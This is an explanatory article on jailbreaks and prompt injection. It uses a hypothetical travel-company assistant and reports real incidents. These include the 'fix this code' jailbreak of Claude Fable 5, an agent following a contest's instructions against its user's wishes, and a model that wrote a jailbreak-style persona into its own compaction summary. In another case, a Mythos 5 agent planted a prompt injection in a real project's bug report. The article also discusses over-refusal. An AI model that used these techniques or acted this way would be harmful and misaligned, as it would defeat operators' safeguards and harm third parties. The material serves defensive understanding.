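# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the limits of prompt-based safety

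## How a model reads its safety instructions

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is one that its developers have trained further so that its continuations are replies in a conversation. Operators are the companies or people who build products on chat models, such as tutoring apps, shopping assistants and support desks. They seldom train a model from scratch. They usually rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and adapt it by writing a system prompt, which is ordinary text placed before every conversation to describe how the model should behave. A system prompt often includes a safety prompt, the part that deals with harm and misuse by listing, for example, topics to refuse, data to keep private and actions that need a human's approval. An operator practises prompt-based safety when the main safeguard is the safety prompt and the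 model's tendency to follow it.

In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer or operator meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party puts text in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. Most customers attempt neither, so a safety prompt that works well with them may still fail against someone who does.

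A travel company might, for example, put a support assistant on its website with two safety rules in the system prompt: no refunds above $100 without staff approval, and no disclosure of other customers' bookings. At first the assistant can only talk. Later the company connects it to email and the booking system, so it can read messages, look up reservations and issue refunds. The assistant is now an agent, a model that can act through tools, but the wording of its two rules hasn't changed.

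### One sequence, with tags

A chat model has a single input. Before each reply, the application gathers the system prompt, the customer's messages, the model's earlier replies and any tool results. It tags each piece with its source and joins them all into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. When the customer writes back, the model processes the whole conversation again with the new message at the end.

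So the model processes the refund rule in the same sequence as the rest of its input. The rule is a couple of dozen tokens near the start of a sequence that may run to many thousands, and like all the other tokens, they affect the reply by shifting probabilities. In a well-trained model, they may shift them far enough to make an unapproved promise of $400 very unlikely, but nothing in the calculation sets its probability to zero.

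The tags identify each message's role. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025): system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for the operator's messages, user for the customer's, assistant for the model's own, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search. OpenAI therefore puts an operator's system prompt under the developer tag, though many people still call it a system prompt.

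The application sets these tags, and the model does not. A customer who types that they are the company's head of refunds still types it inside a user message. That much is ordinary software and quite dependable. But a tag records the channel through which words arrived, which is a different thing from who composed them. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as a catch-all for data that someone wants to hand to the model, and a customer can easily paste in a web page without having read to the bottom of it. In one of the Spec's examples a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line asks for a search of the user's email for sensitive data. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary the user asked for and to check whether the user really meant the odd line. (Models can also misjudge which role a passage belongs to, even where the tags are right.)

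### Who outranks whom

Tags are of little use unless they are ranked. Wallace and colleagues proposed a ranking in 2024, the "instruction hierarchy", and *Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reprints their illustration of it. The system message has the highest privilege, followed by the user's message, the model's own outputs and, last, tool outputs. In the illustration, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and the model runs a web search. One result contains an instruction to email the conversation history to a stranger, and another contains the score. Under the hierarchy, the model should ignore the instruction and reply with the score.

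OpenAI (2024) published its first draft of the Model Spec in May of the same year. By the October 2025 edition the order had six levels, which map onto the travel company like this:

| Level | Where it comes from | In the travel company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself; no message can override it | Bans on helping with the gravest harms |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Rules that OpenAI varies by product or by the user's age |
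| Developer | The operator | The $100 limit and the privacy rule |
| User | The customer | "Please refund my ticket" |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Tone and manner |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, the model's earlier replies | An email in the inbox, a note in a booking record |

To apply the order, OpenAI says the model should first gather every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop those that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes. Text on the bottom row does not count as a candidate instruction unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it. That exception matters a lot for agents. If the travel company writes "handle the requests that arrive by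 email" into its system prompt, it has delegated some authority to anyone who can send an email, and the model has to work out how much.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, as set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the same limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". In a change that affects agents, the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions dropped from root level to user level, where a user can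 explicitly override it. This may have little practical effect, given what users could already authorise.

OpenAI now puts more weight on intent and wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". This mostly helps safety prompts. A model that understands why the company set a $100 limit should also refuse to pay four refunds of $90 on one ticket, even though the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid it. But this approach also leaves more to the model's judgement, which a customer can try to sway. OpenAI had anticipated this in the 2025 edition, where it tells the model not to accept arguments from lower-ranking messages about how to apply higher-ranking rules.

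### Trained, not forced

All of this describes how OpenAI wants a model to behave. Getting a model to behave that way is a separate task, because nobody can write the order of authority into a neural network the way a programmer writes a rule into ordinary software. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

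OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one way to teach a model the order, using reinforcement learning. The researchers build a conversation with a high-ranking message that sets a simple constraint, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the model's reply kept to the constraint, and the model earns a reward if it did. Training on many such conversations makes the rewarded kind of reply more likely.

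The constraints are deliberately simple. A model that fails to follow a complicated instruction may just have been unable to carry it out. For subjective instructions, another model usually does the grading, and it makes mistakes of its own. The researchers also had to block the shortcut of over-refusal, or refusing requests that a model should have answered, because a model that refuses everything rarely breaks a rule.

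On OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between developer and user, the training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.83 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. On the developer-against-user version of TensorTrust, an academic benchmark, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, and the model's win rate in general chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

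Every item in a test like this contains a conflict, and most support conversations contain none, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that one customer in twenty will extract a forbidden refund. GPT-5 Mini is also a small model, and larger ones may do better. Still, training produces a rate of compliance rather than a guarantee. OpenAI warned in the 2025 edition of the Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the same admission about the new edition.

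### What operators use system prompts for

Operators use system prompts for more than safety. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics: the model's role and identity, its capabilities, its communication style, compliance and safety, the tools and setting it works in, its values, and the quality of its answers. All seven appeared both in prompts for general-purpose products and in prompts for single-purpose bots. Lengths varied widely, with nine prompts published by Anthropic averaging 11,714 characters and 17 Microsoft templates averaging 616. The sample is lopsided, since 1,107 of the prompts belong to custom GPTs, the chatbots that users can configure inside ChatGPT, and many of the others come from public collections of leaked prompts. It is probably a better guide to what people write in general than to what a company's lawyers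 would approve.

Researchers hope for even more from system-level instructions than operators do. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found eight goals for these instructions. Six concern how the system behaves: alignment with the values of the people involved, accessible control, adaptation to a domain, performance, stability and security. The other two are writing and maintaining the instructions, and auditing them. For each goal, some papers claim that prompts help and others claim that they fall short.

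Operators still rely on prompts because they need few resources and are quick to change. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt engineering an efficient tool for organisations with few resources, whereas retraining requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a lot of computing power. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted racist personas, and xAI blamed unauthorised changes to its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues trace how xAI deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims from that prompt on 9 July, added a reworded one on 12 July and made further changes on 15 July. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the product in minutes, which lets operators fix problems quickly but also lets harmful changes take effect just as fast.

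A prompt is also something anyone can read. A manager at the travel company can open the file and find the $100 limit in plain English, but no one can find it by reading the model's weights. Governments have begun to make use of this. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies may disclose the system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks developers to include the system prompt in the specification they give to evaluators.

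Nothing in a prompt enforces its instructions. The manager who reads the refund rule learns what the company intended, but has to look elsewhere to find out what the assistant does. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" and of "regulating what is legible rather than what is operational". They cite studies in which models failed to keep following instructions in long conversations, and some in which models followed lower-ranking instructions more reliably than higher-ranking ones. Only tests can show how often a safety prompt works with ordinary users, and model developers rarely report systematic tests of their own prompts.

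### Four places for a safeguard

To understand how defences fail, it helps to separate four places where they can sit: the prompt, the model's training, a classifier around the model, and the permissions of the surrounding software. Jaiswal and colleagues draw a common distinction between defences that developers train into a model and defences that someone adds around it at run time. That distinction is sensible for thinking about cost, but too coarse for thinking about failure, because it groups a sentence in the prompt with a check in the refund software, and the two have almost nothing in common except that both are added at run time.

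In the prompt, the travel company can state its rules exactly, including the $100. They hold for as long as the model follows them.

The developer mostly controls training, which shapes what the model refuses and whose instructions it puts first in every product built on it. The travel company could in principle train its refund limit into a model, but it would have to retrain the model whenever the limit changed. The prompt's sentence about $100 works only because training has taught the model to put the operator's text above the customer's, so a message that defeats this training also makes the sentence ineffective.

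A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not. The travel company might run one on every outgoing reply to catch someone else's booking details. The classifier can stop a reply that the main model has already written, but it is also a trained model and will sometimes miss a leak or block a harmless message.

Ordinary code enforces permissions. The refund function can reject any amount above $100 unless a member of staff has approved it, and the booking system can return only the records of the customer who has logged in. The large refund then fails even if an attacker has persuaded the model to issue it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes a related idea, an agreed scope for each task with a maximum cost and a list of permitted tools, and compares it to the security principle of least privilege (giving a program no more access than its job needs). Such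 a scope is only an instruction to the model until software enforces it. Permissions also govern only actions and data, so they cannot stop the assistant from being rude or from promising in writing a refund that it has no power to pay.

Products can combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), about the company's always-on personal agents, lists a model built to understand what users mean, custom rules in which users set their preferences, a separate check before the agent acts, and a protected workspace for each agent.

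Where the travel company put its rules mattered less when the assistant could only talk. If it broke the refund rule, it gave a customer wrong information in a chat window, which staff could correct before any money moved. It could not reveal a booking because it had no way to look one up. With access to email and the booking system, an assistant that breaks the same rules can pay out the money or send one customer's itinerary to someone else who asks for it. It also reads emails from people who are not customers. If the company added these tools and changed nothing else, its only protection is two sentences in the system prompt and the model's training to follow them.

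## Well-meaning requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection told apart

The travel company's assistant can now read email and issue refunds, so the company could lose $400 to three different people. The assistant might give in to a bereaved customer who pleads for her money back. It might pay a fraudster in the chat window who claims to run the refunds department. It might also follow an order to pay in an email from a hotel that supplies rooms to the company. Whether firmer wording in the refund rule would help depends on who got the money. A manager who looked only at the accounts could miss this, because they would show an unapproved $400 each time.

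### Four questions

The manager can tell the cases apart by asking who wants the bad outcome, who bears the harm, which channel the text comes through to reach the model, and what counts as a failure. The bad outcome is whatever the developer or operator set out to prevent, even something as small as an unapproved refund of $101.

| | Well-meaning request | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
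| Who wants the bad outcome? | Nobody | The user | A third party |
| Who bears the harm? | Often the user; sometimes the operator or someone else | The operator, or people outside the conversation | The user, the operator or the operator's other customers |
| Through which channel does the text arrive? | The user's message | The user's message, or a file the user supplies | Material the model reads, such as emails, web pages and tool results |
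| What counts as failure? | A harmful answer, or the refusal of a request that deserved one | The model does what its developer or operator meant to prevent | The model acts on the third party's text against the wishes of its user or operator |

Suppose the bereaved customer's father has died, she can't use her $400 ticket, and she writes three long paragraphs asking for a refund. She has never heard of the $100 limit, and a refund approved by staff would suit her just as well. Her request is well-meaning because she isn't trying to defeat any safeguard, even if the answer could do harm. The assistant might make the mistake of paying her on the spot. Or it might state the limit and end the conversation without mentioning that staff can approve larger sums, in which case she may lose money the company would gladly have returned. The second mistake is a form of over-refusal, and a company that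 tests only for forbidden payments will never notice it.

The customer who poses as staff writes in the same chat window, under the same user tag, and may tell the same story about a funeral. But he also claims to be the head of refunds and to have approved the payment himself. He knows that a rule blocks the payment and is trying to get past it. If the assistant pays, he has jailbroken it, and the company loses the money. If he instead asks for another customer's itinerary and gets it, the harm falls on that customer, who has no part in the conversation.

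With the hotel's email, there may be no customer present. The assistant opens the morning's messages and finds one containing an invoice, followed by an order to refund $400 to a card the hotel names. If the assistant obeys, this is a prompt injection. The difficulty is that the company has asked the assistant to handle email, and most of what hotels ask for is proper. When the same hotel writes that a burst pipe has closed a room and asks the assistant to move the guests, the company wants the assistant to do it. Following an emailed instruction is therefore a failure only when the company would not have wanted the assistant to follow it, and the assistant often has to judge this without a rule that covers the case.

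The channel through which text arrives is a good clue to whether it is a well-meaning request, a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but it can mislead. A fraudster might post a "discount code" on social media that is really a set of instructions for the assistant, and an unsuspecting customer might paste it into the chat. The text then carries the user tag, like the pasted article in OpenAI's Model Spec. It is still a prompt injection, because the customer only wanted a discount and the instructions serve the fraudster.

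### Where the terms came from

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on his blog in September 2022 for a trick that Riley Goodside had just demonstrated on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form and careless software runs it. In both kinds of injection, a program joins its developer's text to text from someone the developer has no reason to trust, and the machine processes the result as a whole.

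In that early example, the untrusted text came from the user. An application prompted GPT-3 to translate whatever the user typed, and the user typed an instruction to do something else. By the table's definitions, this would be a harmless jailbreak. People who call a user's own override a prompt injection are therefore closer to the original usage than those who correct them. Willison (2026) still describes prompt injection as an attack on applications built on top of language models.

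In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues described how a third party can attack a model without talking to it, by leaving instructions in a web page or email that the model later retrieves while working for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

Once people began to speak of "indirect" prompt injection, a user's own attempt to override instructions became known as "direct" prompt injection, and many developers now use both terms. OpenAI uses them in its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's test results and risks. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains, direct prompt injection there means a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect attack hides malicious instructions in material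 that reaches the model through a tool. But in *Understanding prompt injections*, written for the public, OpenAI uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party, "not the user nor the AI".

A headline figure for one kind of attack can mislead readers about the other. In results that OpenAI updated in August 2026, the highest attack success rate against any GPT-5.6 model in the indirect tests was 3.77%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Because these were different tests, the gap does not show how much harder one kind of attack is to stop. But a travel company worried about attacks hidden in its suppliers' emails would be misinformed by the 0.05% figure, which covers only direct attacks.

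*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attack subverts. A jailbreak serves the user and subverts the intent of the people who designed the model's safeguards, while a prompt injection subverts the intent of the user. This test classifies the pasted discount code correctly, which a rule based on the channel would not. For agents, the definition of prompt injection also has to mention the operator. When the assistant works through the inbox at six in the morning, no user is present, and the hotel's email subverts the intent of the operator, the travel company.

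### "Fix this code"

In June 2026 a dispute about a jailbreak took one of the most capable models then available off the market for two and a half weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic relied mainly on training and classifiers to prevent misuse, rather than on a safety prompt.

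Researchers at Amazon then found a way past these safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues". It refused, but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the fixes.

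A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Comparing the repaired file with the original shows where the flaw was.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. At their urging, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls that barred access for all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working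 for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) includes a fuller account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious. Other motives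 may have played a part. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic mostly disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. It also doubted that any developer could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over findings like this one would in effect stop new releases across the industry.

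Moussouris went further and rejected the word itself. Defenders have to be able to ask a model to fix a file, explain the fix and test it, she wrote, and "that is not a guardrail bypass". She called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" instead, according to The Decoder. Her assessment deserves weight because she had read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. Anthropic chose her to read it, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison reproduces, that the company was not paying her. An open letter from about 100 security professionals also called for an end to the controls, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not yet read the report when they signed.

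Moussouris's account differs from Anthropic's in one detail. She mentions scripts that test the fixes, while Anthropic later wrote that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. They may be describing much the same thing, since one way to check a fix is to try the attack on both the old and new versions. Anthropic reported that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

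The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks working together "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

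The only publicly known change is a new classifier that Anthropic trained, which by its own figures blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about blocking this narrow technique but right about the effect on defenders, because Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The new safeguard therefore restricts access to Fable 5's abilities but doesn't prevent users from finding these particular bugs.

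The parties applied different tests for whether the finding was a jailbreak. Moussouris looked at the purpose of the request, which was to repair code, while Sacks looked at the worst use someone might make of the access. Anthropic defines a jailbreak as a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and treats severity separately. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it classed this finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak, by contrast, unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

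Anthropic's label fits the definition in the table. After a refusal, Amazon's researchers reworded their request and got much of what the refusal was meant to withhold. They wanted the blocked output, though they meant no harm. A programmer who had never seen the refusal and typed the same three words about her own code would be making a well-meaning request. Fable 5 would receive the same kind of text from both and might give both the same answer, so a safeguard that checks only the text cannot allow her request and block theirs.

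### Asking plainly, and asking again

A malicious user can sometimes succeed with an ordinary request. For example, a thief might buy an $80 ticket with a stolen card, cancel it an hour later and politely ask the travel company's assistant to refund the fare to a different card. The amount is under the limit and the booking is the thief's own, so neither of the company's two rules forbids the refund, and the assistant pays it. This is fraud but not a jailbreak, because the company had not thought to write a rule against such a refund and the assistant did nothing its instructions were meant to prevent.

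Now suppose the thief asks for $400 in one plain sentence, with no false identity or story, and the assistant pays that too. This time it is a jailbreak, because the company did mean to prevent it. The thief needed only luck. A forbidden reply is never quite impossible, so even an unskilled person may eventually get one by asking often enough.

If the assistant gives vague answers, the bereaved customer might also write seven times, adding a detail about the funeral each time. Her purpose has not changed since the first message, and she still knows of no rule she might be breaking, though the conversation can look very much like an attacker wearing the assistant down. If the assistant gives in on the seventh message, the company has lost $400 to a well-meaning request.

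But if the assistant tells her about the limit and she replies by asking for four separate refunds of $100, she is knowingly trying to get round a safeguard. If it works, it is a jailbreak. She is still honest and grieving, and the company might well have approved the money if she had asked a member of staff. Someone counting attacks in the company's logs would have to decide from her words alone at what point she became an attacker. Any count of jailbreaks in real traffic depends on many such decisions.

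### Injections without an attacker, and an attack without an instruction

The definition of prompt injection is hard to apply when a third party wrote the text without intending to manipulate a model. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had been running internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. Under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened a public submission.

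This meets the literal definition because a third party's text, in material the model was reading, led it to act against its user's wishes. But the contest's organisers had written their instructions for ordinary entrants, and nobody wanted the bad outcome, which matches the table's entry for a well-meaning request. It was an accident that worked in the same way as an attack, and a company that searched its incoming email only for malicious text would have missed it.

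In September 2026 OpenAI published a stranger case, among six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Agents that work on long tasks eventually run out of room for text, so they summarise what they have done and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. According to the report, which Willison quotes at length, a model in training was adding a feature to web software when it wrote such a summary and ended it with instructions unrelated to the task. It told the summary's reader, which would be the same model a moment later, that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments.

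The passage reads like the personas that people have long pasted into chatbots to try to jailbreak them, but no person had supplied this one. After compaction, the model went back to work without mentioning the new instructions, and they were missing from a later summary. OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behaviour. It said this had happened extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced the final model, Astra.

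Willison files this under "self-generated prompt injections", and the name fits the mechanism, since stray instructions had got into material that the model would later read. OpenAI's public definition excludes it because the text came from the AI. The four questions also give an odd result. The instructions arrived through the channel an injection would use, but neither a third party nor a user was behind them, so it was not an attack, and OpenAI found no harm. Still, a defence against prompt injection that treats everything the model has written as safe would have let these instructions through, and other instructions might have caused harm.

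The opposite case, with an attacker but no planted instruction, came up in August 2026. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run hostile software, and says it works 80% of the time. The agent downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs ordinary-looking code that loads a malicious file from it. Willison first filed this as a prompt injection. A reader objected that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website, and Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack". The third party, the victim and the channel are the same as in a prompt injection. The distinction makes no practical difference to the victim, but it matters to anyone choosing a defence, because training a model to ignore planted instructions does not help when there are none.

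The third party behind a prompt injection can also be an AI model. In late July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to solve a hacking challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. Among other methods, it hid a prompt injection in a bug report, aimed at coding agents run by other companies or volunteers that might read the report. Anyone running one of those agents would have faced an ordinary prompt injection.

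### Intent and skill

These cases are easier to sort if intent and technical skill are considered separately. The thief who asks plainly for $400 has bad intent but uses no skill. Amazon's researchers were skilled and had no bad intent, and the wording they found was three words long. The bereaved customer has neither bad intent nor skill, but she can cost the company as much as the thief. An assistant that watches only for elaborate messages will miss the thief, and watching only for hostility will miss anyone who is polite.

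Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of offensive task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. None of the criteria concerns the intent of the person who found the jailbreak. A technique that needs expert prompting and many retries scores lower than one that works on the first attempt.

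On this scale, "fix this code" would score low for capability, since weaker models could find the same flaws, and high for ease of access, since newspapers have printed it. The effort is harder to rate, because the prompt is trivial but Moussouris describes several manual steps after it. For anyone who relies on a safety prompt, ease of access matters most, because the thief can copy a published jailbreak that may have taken an expert weeks to find.

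## What safety prompts achieve with ordinary users

Few of the people who write to a travel company are thieves. Most customers want a refund, a different seat or an answer about luggage, and the assistant can fail them even when nobody is attacking it. The bereaved customer needs it to use some judgement and point her to the staff who can approve her refund. It couldn't do that if its safety prompt made it avoid the subject. If she writes seven times, the assistant must still follow the rule in its seventh reply. Researchers have tested prompts against all of these demands, though mostly in 2025 and on models that developers have since replaced.

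### A trial with 2,302 people

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2025 with 2,302 adults in the UK. Each participant chatted for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The trial had nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth they talked about hobbies. The eight conditions combined a minimal or safety-oriented prompt, general or specific advice, and a model with or without personal details about the participant. The safety-oriented prompt used methods from psychological therapy, such as goal-setting.

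A classifier checked each reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new one if the advice looked harmful. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the classifier, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one such message. The safety prompt had no detectable effect on the rate. The estimated effect was 0.22 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.77), where a positive value means more harmful messages with the safety prompt.

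Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting "has limited impact on the safety profile of LLM advice". That is more than 22 people can establish. About 1,000 participants received each kind of prompt in the eight advice conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 22 were among them. A useless safety prompt would leave about 11 on each side, and one that halved the risk would leave about 15 against 7. But 22 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 13% of the time. The split would have to reach about 17 against 5 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual standard. So a trial of this size has a fair chance of spotting a prompt that prevents 70% of these encounters, and would probably miss one that prevents half. (The researchers' own analysis counted messages rather than people, but it faced the same shortage of harmful ones.)

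GPT-4o gave slightly less advice under the safety prompt, so the prompt did have some effect. But very little harm was left for the prompt to remove, because OpenAI had already trained the model to avoid harmful responses.

The 0.09% figure is uncertain. The researchers reviewed only the messages that the classifier had flagged, so any harmful advice it missed was not counted. The experts who labelled the classifier's training examples also disagreed a good deal about what was harmful. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across subjects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers then dropped the least consistent graders. The setting was also mild, with one short chat, a general population rather than a clinical one, and a warning to treat the advice with caution.

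Even a low rate of potentially harmful messages can matter when a system has many users. If an operator had a million users like these and no classifier, about 9,600 would see such a message. Many might act on it, because 75.6% of the people in the advice conditions said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice, and the share stayed above 60% when the stakes were high.

A broader definition of harm produces a very different failure rate. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tested ten frontier models in 48,540 simulated conversations, with matching scenarios for teenagers and adults. Another language model graded the replies on 809 measures of whether they supported or undermined the user's wellbeing. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harm in only 53.1%. Experts reviewed a selection of the grades, and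 a majority agreed with 83.3% of them.

MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* found that the most common weakness was in supporting users' own learning and agency. A tutoring app that writes a pupil's whole essay might fail on this measure, though few of the experts in the British trial would have called its reply harmful. The two tests also sampled conversations differently. ImpactBench's scenarios test for particular behaviours, so its results don't mean that nearly half of ordinary chats are harmful. Operators have to decide which failures to count before they can judge whether a safety prompt works with well-meaning users.

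### Refusing the right requests

A safety prompt can make more difference when the model has had little safety training. A small experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety compared two open models from 2025, each with about eight billion parameters. RealSafe-R1-8B had extra safety training, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B did not. The experimenter wrote three system prompts: a few sentences asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of specific rules. Each model received the same kinds of question with no system prompt, with each prompt alone, and with every combination of the three.

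Most of the questions came from OR-Bench, a public benchmark for over-refusal. It contains requests that sound dangerous but that a model should answer, such as how to write a suspicious-looking email to test your own company's spam filter. It also contains toxic requests that a model should refuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses, and it is only meaningful alongside the refusal rate for toxic ones.

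All the prompts greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of toxic requests, and with suitable prompts it came within 5% of the safety-trained model. It also wrongly refused acceptable requests less often, at about half the rate on the hardest ones and between a fifth and a tenth of the rate on ordinary borderline ones.

The result is encouraging but weak. The experimenter ran each condition three times on a few hundred questions, and the results varied so much that significance tests seemed pointless. One model was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, so the safety training may not explain all of the difference. RealSafe was also easy to beat on over-refusal, because it refused between 98% and 100% of the hardest acceptable requests.

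The shortest prompt caused the most over-refusal in the DeepSeek model. It told the model to refuse unsafe requests but hardly explained which ones were unsafe, so the model may have refused when it was unsure. If that is the reason, the travel company did well to write "$100" into its rule instead of asking the assistant to be careful with refunds. In a further test with three commercial models, prompts increased refusals of both kinds, but the pattern from DeepSeek didn't hold for GPT-4o. The list of principles caused the least over-refusal on hard questions in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the specific rules caused the least in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an operator who changes models would have to test the prompt again.

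These findings are compatible with the British trial. The DeepSeek model often complied with toxic requests when it had no system prompt, so a prompt had many failures to prevent. GPT-4o gave harmful advice about once in 1,100 messages.

### More rules, less compliance

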